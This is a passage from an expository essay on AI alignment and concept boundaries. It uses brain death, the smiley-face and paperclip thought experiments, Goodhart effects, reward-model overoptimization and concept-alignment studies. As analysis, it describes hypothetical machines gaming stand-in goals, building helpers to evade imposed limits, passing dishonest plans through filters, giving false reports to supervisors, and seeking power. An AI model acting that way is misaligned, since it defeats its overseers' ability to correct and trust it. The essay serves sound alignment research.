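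English speakers all form the plural of "selfie" in the same way, but doctors, philosophers and religious communities disagree about whether a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is dead. They have had since the 1960s to reflect on the question and have reached several answers. A machine that reasoned about death exactly as people do might also reach several. Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different ways of doing philosophy. He compares the question of whose philosophy a machine should follow to the older question of whose values it should have, and doesn't try to answer either. His argument therefore gives the machine a definite target only where people's methods lead to the same answer.

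### Do boundary cases matter less?

Carlsmith also suggests that the question of how to extend a concept often matters less as its answer becomes less clear. Suppose someone who values life comes across a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern that copies itself in a simple grid-based computer model. There may be no answer about whether it is alive. If it does count as alive, the features that make it a strange example of life probably also give it less of what made ordinary living things valuable.

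Brain death fits this description for some people. If life matters because of the experience of living it, a patient who will never be conscious again has lost most of what mattered, whether we call the patient dead or alive. That may be why only about a quarter of the people in Ludka and colleagues' survey wanted continued treatment for themselves, though the rest may have had other reasons, such as sparing their families.

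A boundary case carries less value only when it lacks a feature that the value depended on. A patient with total amnesia lacks one of the usual features of a living person, yet hardly anyone thinks it less serious to kill such a patient. In brain death, people disagree about whether the value depended on what is missing. McMath's parents, for example, did not regard their daughter as a marginal example of life with a reduced claim to protection. A machine that set the case aside as unimportant would therefore be taking a side in that disagreement.

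The automaton is also an easy example because no inheritance or transplant depends on how we classify it. Whether a brain-dead patient counts as dead affects the person who needs the transplant and the surgeon who might otherwise be committing a crime, even if we suppose that the patient has nothing left to lose.

Carlsmith's suggestion works much better for vagueness of degree than for vagueness of criterion. If the value of a life depends on how much the brain can do, a machine that sets the threshold of brain function one cell too high or too low makes almost no difference to anything of value. But switching from a heart criterion to a brain criterion reclassifies every patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped working, and the people who disagree about which criterion to use think the choice matters a great deal.

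Carlsmith lists whether a fetus is a person among the questions that people may get wrong while life goes on. He says such mistakes can be quite harmful, but his main concern is with mistakes that put civilisation permanently on the wrong path. Brain death has not been a mistake of that kind. American states have changed their definitions of death before, New Jersey makes an exception that its neighbours don't, and critics can still argue for changing the tests or the law. Those options would be less useful if most hospitals relied on a few models that agreed with one another, because a shared mistake would be harder to notice.

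## Does pursuing a goal push a machine towards boundary cases?

Doctors produced the first brain-dead patients with beating hearts by accident, when they put people on ventilators to try to save them. A machine with a goal could have a reason to produce more. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to keep as many patients alive as possible, and the machine counts anyone with a pulse as alive. Every brain-dead patient on a ventilator adds one to its total. If maintaining such a patient costs less than curing a sick one, the machine can get the highest total by filling the wards with brain-dead patients. Before the machine took over, the doctors might have disagreed with it about whether one patient in 10,000 was alive. A few years later, they might disagree with it about most of the patients.

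A low rate of disagreement between people and a machine is reassuring only while the mix of cases stays the same, and a machine that acts on its category can change that mix.

### How a search finds rare mistakes

Suppose a machine's category wrongly accepts one option in every 1,000. An inspector who checks 100 options at random will probably find nothing wrong. But a search over N independent options meets at least one wrongly accepted option with probability

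1 − (1 − 0.001)^N,

which is 0.63 for 1,000 options and 0.99995 for 10,000.

A machine that meets a bad option won't necessarily choose it. If the machine takes the highest-scoring option it accepts, it will choose a bad one only if that option outscores all the correct ones. The table shows how much depends on this assumption about scores, using a category that accepts 99 options correctly and one wrongly out of every 1,000.

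| Options searched | Chance of meeting a wrongly accepted option | Chance of choosing one if they score like correct options | Chance of choosing one if half of them outscore every correct option | Chance of choosing one if all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 40% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Wrongly accepted options make up 1% of everything the category accepts. If they score like the correct ones, the chance of choosing one stays at 1% however long the search runs. But if even half of them score higher than every correct option, a long enough search will almost always choose a wrong one.

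Real options are rarely independent. If all of a machine's mistakes involve one odd feature, it can examine any number of options without that feature and make no mistakes. But a machine that keeps adjusting an option to raise its score may make a mistake in far fewer than 1,000 steps. Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched for pictures that image classifiers disagreed about, and found about a thousand of a kind that would seldom turn up in an ordinary photo album.

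### The molecular smiley face

The best-known explanation of why the wrongly accepted options would score higher comes from a debate about machines trained to recognise human happiness. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a more intelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

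In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines training data in which smiles are positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are negative ones. A machine trained on this data later becomes far more capable and encounters a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits the training data counts the molecular face as a smile, and another doesn't. So far this is the same ambiguity as in the four-feature example, and the machine might happen to learn the right rule.

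Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why ambiguity can do more damage when a machine has something to maximise. If the goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible, each face should use as little material as possible. A face a thousandth as wide, with the same proportions and density, needs only a billionth of the material, so the machine can make a billion times as many. The best faces for this goal are therefore the smallest ones that still fit the category, and these are also the least like the faces in the training photographs. In the table's terms, the bad options here outscore all the good ones.

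Testing might not reveal the problem. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its designers hoped. It starts making molecular faces only once it has the technology.

Yudkowsky adds that the proposal would fail even if the machine had a perfect category of smiles. A machine that counted only human smiles could still remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. The machine and its designers would agree about what a smile is, but the goal would be wrong because it leaves out the happiness that made smiles worth having.

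### Would an intelligent machine make this mistake?

Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks most people would agree, because a machine clever enough to control a galaxy should be able to tell a smiley face from a person.

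Yudkowsky seems right to answer that telling two things apart is easy but does not settle whether both belong to the category. Anyone can tell the *Mona Lisa* from a living woman, but someone sorting artworks would still say that she is smiling. Mishra and colleagues' experiment with small language models showed that knowing what people mean is also different from acting on it.

The objection has become stronger since 2008, however. Yudkowsky was criticising a plan to build values from a classifier trained on facial expressions. Current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that they therefore acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their goals. A machine that already has a rich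 concept of happiness may be less likely to learn a rule about mouth shapes instead.

Loosemore also suggests safeguard code that makes the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans might conflict with their intentions. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky accepts that checking is a good idea, but warns that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't have to consult them about the rewiring first.

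They seem to have different machines in mind. A machine that maximises approval has a reason to manufacture it, whereas one that needs approval before it acts gains nothing by manufacturing it afterwards. If the second machine counts the rewiring as an act, it needs approval for that too. This second machine, Loosemore's version, looks much safer, though that depends on what it counts as an act and as approval.

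### Why even paperclips have a boundary problem

In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the difficulty in the smiley face example would arise even for someone who wanted only a universe full of paperclips, and so does not depend on the subtlety of human happiness.

A person shows a machine many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples and glue sticks. The machine learns to sort new objects as the person does, and the person then gives it the goal of making whatever it classes as paperclips. The machine considers making paperclip shapes out of a few molecules. The person never thought of these, and so never showed the machine that size matters. If asked, the person would have agonised for a while and decided that they weren't real paperclips, but the machine classes them as paperclips and fills the universe with them.

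An office worker wants paperclips to hold papers together, so they can classify a strange object by trying it on some papers. That test is no use to someone who values paperclips for their own sake. The machine's classification has to match what this person would have decided about an object they never considered, and Yudkowsky sees no simple experiment that would reveal that decision.

Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. One of his examples is fatal poison. One poison might destroy a kidney, and another might destroy nearly all of the brain but leave enough to keep the body breathing with hospital care. People would call only the second fatal, because they care much more about the brain. A chemist who knew everything about both substances could not derive this distinction from their chemistry.

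People can choose goals with sharper boundaries. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Each diamond counts in proportion to its number of atoms, so the machine gains nothing by making diamonds small. This should remove most of the smiley-face problem, provided nothing unexpected satisfies the definition. Model splintering would remain a problem, because the machine may come to describe matter using concepts that don't obviously correspond to "carbon atom". Most of what people value also has no definition this precise.

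### When a stand-in stops working

A machine usually pursues a stand-in for what people want, such as smiles for happiness or a pulse for life. In *extremal Goodhart*, the stand-in tracks the real goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. The term is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. Happier people smile more, so a care home that got its residents to smile a little more would probably be making them happier. But we can't use this relation to judge whether residents are happy in a home where everyone smiles all day, because no such homes exist in ordinary life.

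One common cause is that the stand-in leaves out a feature. According to Arbital, the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of staff time to divide between treating patients (x hours) and talking to their families (y hours). People value both, with diminishing returns, and the real value is √x + √y, but the machine's score counts only x.

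| Hours treating patients | Hours with families | Machine's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

At first the machine improves the hospital by its own measure and by everyone else's. After the halfway point, its score keeps rising while the hospital's real value falls to well below where it started. Someone who checked only the first few changes would have concluded that the score was a good measure.

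Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this situation more generally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They assume that a person values several features of the world, that these features compete for limited resources, and that the machine's score includes only some of them. They then give conditions under which optimising the score indefinitely makes the real value arbitrarily low. In the hospital example, the real value cannot fall below 10, because even a complete lack of contact with families reduces it by only a limited amount. If the real value were log x + log y, it would fall without limit as y approached zero.

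Leaving conversations with families out of the score does harm only because they compete with treatment for resources. If treating patients always involved talking to their families, the omission would do no harm. Similarly, heartbeat was a safe stand-in for brain function because the two stopped together, until ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working.

Researchers have measured the same pattern in *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one experiment, a language model wrote many answers to the same prompt, and the researchers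 kept the one that a small reward model scored highest.

As the number of answers grew, the small model's score for the winning answer kept rising. The large model's score for that answer rose at first, then levelled off and in many cases fell. Imitators that were larger or trained on more comparisons stayed reliable for longer. The large model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment measured how one network departs from another. Its language models are also far behind current ones. The experiment is still good evidence that selection alone can make a learned standard misleading, since choosing among more answers changes neither the reward model nor the language model.

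### Sorting cats and maximising them

Carlsmith accepts much of this for machines that try to bring about the best possible long-term future by their own standards. He doubts it applies as strongly to the machines he thinks people should build, which would follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action.

He compares recognising cats in photographs unlike any the machine was trained on with producing the most cat-like image possible. His intuition is that recognition requires a less exact match to the human concept. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of cats will still get most unfamiliar photographs right, because nobody chose them to expose the oddity. But a search for the image with the highest cat score looks through the very images where the oddity could cause a mistake.

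The evidence on maximal images depends on how one looks for them. Carlsmith reports that when people ask current models for the most cat-like image, the results are quite reasonable, and setting a face generator's random inputs to their central values produces a normal human face. But these methods may only produce a typical member of the category. Carlsmith leans towards searching for the input that a network scores highest, and points out that people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. Golan and colleagues searched for images on which two robust classifiers would disagree, and often got pictures in which people couldn't recognise anything. Their search maximised disagreement rather than a single category's score, but it suggests that strange images can score higher with a network than familiar ones do.

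Many human values resemble the sorting task. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. They don't look for the most honest action available, which might mean spending the day confessing trivial faults to strangers. Carlsmith says such constraints work as *filters*, and he hopes a machine could treat rules against seizing power the same way. It would only need to recognise the forbidden options and reject them.

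Carlsmith also argues that mistakes about such values are less likely to be catastrophic. A machine that tried to perform the most honest action with a slightly wrong concept of honesty might do something peculiar, but maximising the honesty of its next action wouldn't generally require taking over the world. Control over resources helps with almost any ambitious long-term goal, so a machine with an equally small mistake in a goal of that kind would also have a reason to seek that control. He presents this as his current guess and asks for more rigorous arguments on both sides.

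### Pressure on a filter

A filter is rarely the only thing that guides a machine's choice. If the machine also has a goal, it will choose the permitted option that best serves that goal, which may be one that the filter let through by mistake.

Suppose a company tells a machine to make money without lying. The machine considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 involve a lie. Its filter passes every honest plan and catches 99% of the dishonest ones, so 9,000 honest plans and about ten dishonest ones remain. If the machine picked one of these at random, it would choose a dishonest plan about 0.1% of the time. But if the dishonest plans earn more and the machine picks the most profitable, it will almost certainly choose a dishonest one, even though the filter is just as accurate.

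The comparison with unfamiliar cats only partly holds. A plan may survive a search for profit because the filter wrongly accepted it, whereas new photographs of cats are unusual for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. A classifier's accuracy on new photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter on a powerful search.

Carlsmith lists the *nearest unblocked neighbour* among the difficulties for his own approach. This is the problem that a machine that can't take one route to its goal finds another that is just as harmful. If it won't lie, it looks for a way to succeed that doesn't count as lying in the relevant sense, which tests the boundary of "lying". It might also build a second machine that lies for it. In Arbital's example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material,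 so it stays within the limit by building other machines, which flood the workshop.

Asking for less doesn't reliably help. Even if the owner says that four buckets of water are enough and that adding more brings no extra reward, the machine might still build helpers to raise the probability that the cauldron stays full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Pursuing a goal would push even a machine with a perfect copy of the human category towards boundary cases, because human categories have them too. A machine that agreed with people about what counts as a lie could still mislead them with carefully chosen true statements. Carlsmith notes that this kind of argument, if it works, applies even to machines that conform closely to human moral ideals.

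Transplant medicine may show similar pressure among people who sincerely accept a filter. The goal is to obtain healthy organs, and the dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from a living patient. Organs deteriorate without circulation, so the most useful dead donors are those who most resemble living patients. Surgeons now take organs from brain-dead patients, from patients whose hearts have only just stopped, and from patients whose circulation they have restarted. People disagree about whether the word "dead" applies to patients in each of these groups. Other causes also contributed to these practices, and scholars still dispute how much the demand for organs influenced the Harvard committee.

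A filter comes under more pressure when the machine can search more options and would gain more from the forbidden ones. Carlsmith emphasises the number of options. People can leave the filter fewer ways to fail by limiting the harmful routes open to a machine, which he thinks is much more practical for machines of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. He is less hopeful about making a filter absolute. A machine that gave infinite weight to not lying could put all its effort into reducing the probability that anything it says counts as a lie, and so treat honesty as a quantity to maximise.

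Another response is to narrow the filter. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a teacher who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and numbers with thousands of digits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and stays much closer to the examples. A machine that learned smiles in this way might accept only those on the faces of humans who were feeling pleasure, which would exclude the molecular faces. But it might still use heroin to produce the pleasure, since that is an established method.

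Arbital's other example is a machine that learns to make burritos from five good ones. Its designers could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin as an example to avoid, but it might then accept one containing ricin. If the category is narrow, they don't have to think of every poison, because none of the five good burritos contained any. But the category still has to include a sixth burrito that differs somewhat from the first five. If the machine searches enough recipes while pursuing another goal, such as low cost, it could find one that fits the category but is unsafe to eat.

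## How much agreement is enough for a machine to act on human values?

A machine that judges burrito recipes could agree with its designers about every recipe except one that contains ricin. A percentage agreement score would count that mistake the same as misjudging a recipe with too much salt.

### Weighing disagreements by their cost

*Stake-weighted disagreement* takes the difference into account. It is a sum over the cases where the machine's category differs from the human one:

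stake-weighted disagreement = Σ (how often the machine meets the case × the harm of a wrong verdict on it).

Suppose two machines each make 100,000 decisions a year in a hospital. Machine A agrees with the staff 99.9% of the time, but in all 100 disagreements it classifies a patient as dead whom the staff consider alive. Machine B agrees only 95% of the time, but its 5,000 disagreements are all about the inventory, such as whether bookends are furniture. Suppose also that misfiling a bookend does one unit of harm and treating a living patient as dead does 10,000, which is surely an underestimate.

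| Machine | Agreement with staff | Share of decisions in dispute | Harm of each wrong verdict | Stake-weighted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |
| B | 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A after improvement | 99.999% | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

Machine A scores 200 times worse than Machine B. Even if engineers reduced Machine A's disagreements to one a year, it would still score twice as badly as Machine B.

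A rare mismatch between human and machine categories can be fatal. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) attributes the death of a jaywalking pedestrian, hit by a self-driving Uber, to the system's failure to account for people crossing streets away from crosswalks. A car could recognise everyone on a crosswalk and still have this problem.

The formula also requires a figure for harm, which people dispute too. To McMath's parents, turning off her ventilator meant killing their daughter. A doctor who considered her dead might have thought it a worse mistake to keep the ventilator running while another patient needed the bed. The frequency of each case is also uncertain, because a machine pursuing a goal can make rare cases common.

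Still, the formula shows which tests would be informative. If a machine makes no errors on n randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To bring Machine A down to Machine B's score, the hospital would need to show that Machine A makes fewer than five life-and-death errors per million decisions, which would take about 600,000 error-free test cases. But suppose one decision in 1,000 concerns a patient whose status is unclear, and all the errors fall among those patients. Then about 600 error-free cases drawn from those patients alone would be enough. The hospital would have to know which patients they were, and its staff would have to agree on the right verdicts.

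### Yudkowsky's case for near-exact agreement

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. If so, even a small mismatch between a machine's goals and human morals could eliminate almost all of the future's value.

According to *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024), human value has several dimensions, and Yudkowsky thinks that for some of them, though not all, losing that one alone would make the future worthless. Without boredom, a civilisation might replay one excellent experience for ever. If contact with reality didn't matter, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If consciousness didn't matter, the future might be full of apparent flourishing that nobody experiences.

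Whether such a loss is total depends on how the dimensions combine. If the value of the future is the average of ten dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, losing one still leaves up to 90% of the maximum. If it is their product, losing one leaves nothing. A phone number works like the product, since one wrong digit reaches a stranger, while a phone book with one missing entry is still useful. A future without consciousness would plausibly have no value, because many people think nothing can be good for a being that feels nothing, whereas a future without music seems to lose only part of its value.

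Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different" values. Abolishing boredom is arguably not a small change. But Yudkowsky has also made a more general claim, closer to the problem of category boundaries. He expects that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by a machine following it would fall rapidly.

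Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen. If the altered specification and the true one are unrelated among extreme options, the best option by the altered one should be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little. Carlsmith says this isn't airtight. It assumes that the relation between the two specifications disappears rather than weakens. In the earlier example of a hospital that ignored patients' families, maximising the wrong score reduced the real value by less than a third.

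Some values also seem less fragile than others. Carlsmith gives the example of people who mostly want the future not to contain certain things, such as suffering. A machine that cares at least a little about how things go by other people's standards is another exception, since it might leave them something they value. Carlsmith adds that this kind of niceness could be a narrow target if a machine optimised hard for it.

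Yudkowsky now gives less prominence to the argument that near misses are fatal. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, doesn't rely heavily on it because current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. Yudkowsky expects a machine's goals to roughly fit human ones in training, but the outcome that best satisfies them to be quite different from what humans want. Someone could therefore reject the near-miss argument and still share his pessimism.

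### Would people fail the same test?

No two people have exactly the same values, and one person's values change over a lifetime. Carlsmith points out that if extreme optimisation makes every small difference in values disastrous, as the usual theoretical arguments for fragility claim, then the differences between people should be disastrous too. Yet many people would expect a future shaped by a kind and thoughtful friend to be fairly good, even if the friend cared less than they do about music or wilderness.

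Carlsmith himself replies that AI systems differ from people psychologically much more than people differ from one another. He also allows that the argument could be right about people, in which case we should worry more about one another's ideal futures too.

The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that agreement must be exact. If we can tolerate the difference between two friends but not the difference between a person and an alien, the limit is somewhere in between, and the argument for fragility doesn't show where. Comparisons of current models with people don't show where either, since the models' judgments were close to people's on coarse word meanings but not on who should get a kidney.

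Carlsmith isn't sure that current AI personas are far outside the human range. He adds that if people with different starting values would agree after enough reflection, we should ask how similar a machine's starting values must be for it to reach the same conclusions. A machine could then start with somewhat different values and do no lasting harm, provided it reflected before doing anything irreversible.

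### What convergence would change

If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right and human concepts translate faithfully into a machine's, designers need to find the machine's existing concept of a person and direct its goals at that concept, rather than build the concept from examples and hope that no odd rule fits them equally well. They could still choose the wrong concept, such as "human body" instead of "person", but that mistake is probably easier to notice than a concept of persons that is wrong in a few strange cases.

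Natural abstractions don't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about precision. A sceptic can accept that they exist and still doubt that they make a machine safe. Any mind that studies forests may form the concept of a tree, but that doesn't settle whether a palm is a tree or whether a copse counts as full of trees. If safety depends on many such questions, a machine could have all the natural concepts and still get some of the answers wrong.

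A defender can reply that words refer to clusters of similar things rather than to regions with sharp edges. Two minds can agree on the centre and spread of the cluster of trees without drawing a line between trees and shrubs. Definitions are meant to draw such lines, which may be why they work badly for boundary cases.

A machine that acts has to draw a line somewhere. If someone orders it to clear the trees from a field, it either cuts down the palm or leaves it standing. Two machines trained on slightly different data will estimate the cluster of things called trees slightly differently, so they will draw the line in slightly different places. People run into similar trouble when they talk to one another. The cases between two such lines are hard to test because examples are scarce.

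Many cases can fall near a category's boundary when the category depends on many features. If we model a category as a ball in d dimensions, with one dimension for each feature, the share of its volume in the outer 5% of its radius is 1 − 0.95^d. This is about 10% with two features, 40% with ten and 99% with 100. If cases were spread evenly through a category with 100 features, nearly all would be close to its boundary.

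Real cases bunch together, which is why there are clusters to learn. Most trees, for example, are clearly trees. Two minds that learned the same clusters should therefore agree on nearly every case they ordinarily meet. This argument is much weaker for cases that technology or a machine's own search has moved into the sparse region between clusters. Ventilators, for example, left some patients neither clearly alive nor clearly dead.

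### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith would like people to build instruction-following machines that are *corrigible*, meaning that they don't seize power and they let people correct them or shut them down. He thinks these machines can tolerate much more error than a machine that optimises the whole future without human correction.

Carlsmith imagines one AI system motivated by honesty and another, otherwise identical, motivated by "schmonesty", which produces honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second system isn't pretending to be honest. Carlsmith argues that if the first system is safe partly because it refuses to lie, even to gain power, the second could be safe too, since schmonesty may still overlap with honesty in the situations that matter.

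People already depend on this kind of overlap. In Carlsmith's example, Bob and Sally both care about honesty but would apply the word differently to some far-fetched cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, this difference makes you a little less sure about Bob, but it doesn't mean you should expect him to lie.

How much agreement is enough depends largely on where the human and machine concepts differ. If schmonesty, the machine's version of honesty, permits white lies about a host's cooking, the mismatch hardly matters, however often it comes up. If it permits false reports to the people who supervise the machine, it removes the protection that honesty was supposed to provide. Both versions could pass the same tests if the tests never gave the machine anything to gain from a false report.

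Carlsmith thinks that a corrigible machine with a slightly wrong concept only needs to either follow its instructions in the dangerous situations it actually faces or depart from them in a way that isn't catastrophic. For example, a machine that becomes confused and stops work has failed, but its owners can recover. He says that people have offered underdeveloped arguments for the fragility of value, but that he has seen no similar argument for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in a machine's reasons for refusing dangerous actions would probably lead it to seek power, even if its behaviour in training stayed the same. It would also have to explain why AI systems so often generalise well to new situations.

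The lack of an argument that corrigibility is fragile is only weak evidence that it is robust. The filter on dishonest plans described earlier failed under a search for profit, which is one reason for concern. Carlsmith agrees that a slightly wrong concept is dangerous if it is meant to restrain some other powerful goal. He is more hopeful about a machine that pursues large goals only because it is following instructions. If its concept of instructions failed in a strange situation, it might also stop pursuing those goals, and so become less useful rather than more dangerous.

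Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligent machine would constantly be in situations very unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They think cases where honesty and schmonesty differ would therefore no longer be rare. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could raise a machine's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level. They could also keep training it on random samples of its real work, so that dangerous opportunities would arise in situations like those it was trained on.

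Both proposals require developers to do a lot of careful work before they rely on a machine. Carlsmith also calls relying on powerful systems with alien motives extremely scary. He thinks it could work with systems of intermediate ability, and wants those systems to help people find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Inferring values while mistaking a person's concepts

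A mismatch can also do harm while a machine is still learning what people want. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine watches someone act and infers which rewards the person is pursuing. Most versions assume that the person understands the situation as the machine does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when this assumption is false.

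In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the shortcut and assumes she does too will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Suppose an observer watches three of Alice's trips. On one, the bakery is open to the street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Alice acts on her preferences and beliefs 95% of the time, and the observer starts with no idea which place she prefers. If the observer assumes that she knows about the shortcuts, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 5%. If the observer starts by thinking it equally likely that she does or doesn't know about them, the probability is about 90%.

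Rane and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how much this kind of mistake can cost. They compare the behaviour a machine would learn with and without allowing for the person's own understanding of the task. The difference in value between the two is at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × Δ.

R is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Δ is the largest gap between what an action leads to and what the person expects. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the person misplaces five percentage points of probability, which makes Δ equal to 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 2. If γ is 0.9, it is 9 out of a possible 10. A small conceptual mistake can therefore matter a great deal when the machine gives weight to the distant future, though the formula gives the worst case rather than the likely one.

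The researchers then tested two inference methods on simulated people walking through simple mazes. The mazes had blocks with hard-to-see notches that worked as shortcuts, and some of the simulated people treated the whole block as an obstacle. The standard method modeled only what the person wanted, while the other also modeled whether the person understood the notches. In the hardest scenario, where the person reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, and the other method inferred the right one.

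When 100 people watched the same routes, 70% identified the preference correctly in the hardest scenario and at least 98% did in the other three. Their answers correlated more strongly with those of the method that considered both questions (0.97) than with those of the standard method (0.76), although four scenarios are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers had also told the successful method exactly which misunderstanding to look for, an advantage it wouldn't have outside the laboratory.

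The successful method used a different category of obstacles from the walker's. It treated the notches as passable, while allowing for the possibility that the walker didn't realise people could walk through them. A machine may therefore be able to learn someone's values without adopting their categories, as long as it tracks where those categories differ from its own. It would still need a way to choose whose category to use when it acted. Alice would presumably be glad to hear about the shortcut, but a family that rejects brain death may not regard the hospital's category as better information.

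Rane and colleagues later proposed that agreement is good enough when people can communicate with an AI system as well as they do with one another. Two people can discuss apples well even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. This standard is sensible for everyday cooperation, but doctors and families who speak the same language fluently still disagree about who is dead. The researchers acknowledge that people often lack a shared understanding of complex concepts such as love and democracy. They also think we should require stronger proof of alignment from an AI system than from a person, because we can assume less about what the system means by a word.

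### Do human-like representations help?

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two minds or machines represent the same things in similar ways. Researchers often measure it by asking both of them which of two things is more like a third. Like typicality ratings, it doesn't show where either would draw a category's boundary.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that more alignment isn't always better. In their theoretical model, Alice teaches Bob about a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" Bob interprets her answers using his own sense of similarity, which sometimes disagrees with hers. If they disagree on a fraction ε of comparisons, each answer gives him at most

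1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information.

| Comparisons on which Alice and Bob agree | Questions Bob needs, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 60% | 34 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 0% | 1 |

If Bob disagrees with Alice about everything, he can reverse all her answers and learn as quickly as if they agreed. He learns nothing when they agree half the time, because her answers are then no better than coin tosses. The relation between alignment and learning is therefore U-shaped.

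Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this pattern in 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They compared the five models most aligned with people, the five least aligned and the five closest to average. The most aligned models correctly classified 45% to 60% of natural photographs that most image models get wrong, depending on the measure of alignment. The least aligned classified 22% to 31% correctly, and those closest to average 10% to 18%. The most aligned models were also best at learning new categories from a few examples, and those closest to average were again worse than the least aligned.

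The theory may not be the whole explanation. It predicts that a model will learn well if its similarity judgments are systematically the reverse of people's, but the least aligned models may have learned well for other reasons. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of their design. Alignment explained only about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, and it was a weaker predictor for images of clothing and handwritten digits than for images like those used to measure it. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites the U-shaped result as evidence that higher alignment doesn't always improve performance or bring behaviour closer to people's.

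In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. They then built simple learning agents, each using one language model's similarity judgments. An agent repeatedly chose an action, received a reward based on people's morality rating of it, and used the result to estimate the value of similar actions. After training on 25 of the actions, it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

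Agents with more human-like similarity judgments earned higher moral ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both during learning and on new actions. Repeating the experiment with ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty, gave similar results, except that human-like representations gave no significant advantage on new actions when the agents had to learn how difficult people found each action. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. In a separate simulation, agents whose similarity judgments were too unlike the true ones did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity.

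Wynn and colleagues also found that some mismatches matter more than others. In a simplified version of their mathematics, an agent has learned the values of two actions and estimates the value of a third as

s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t),

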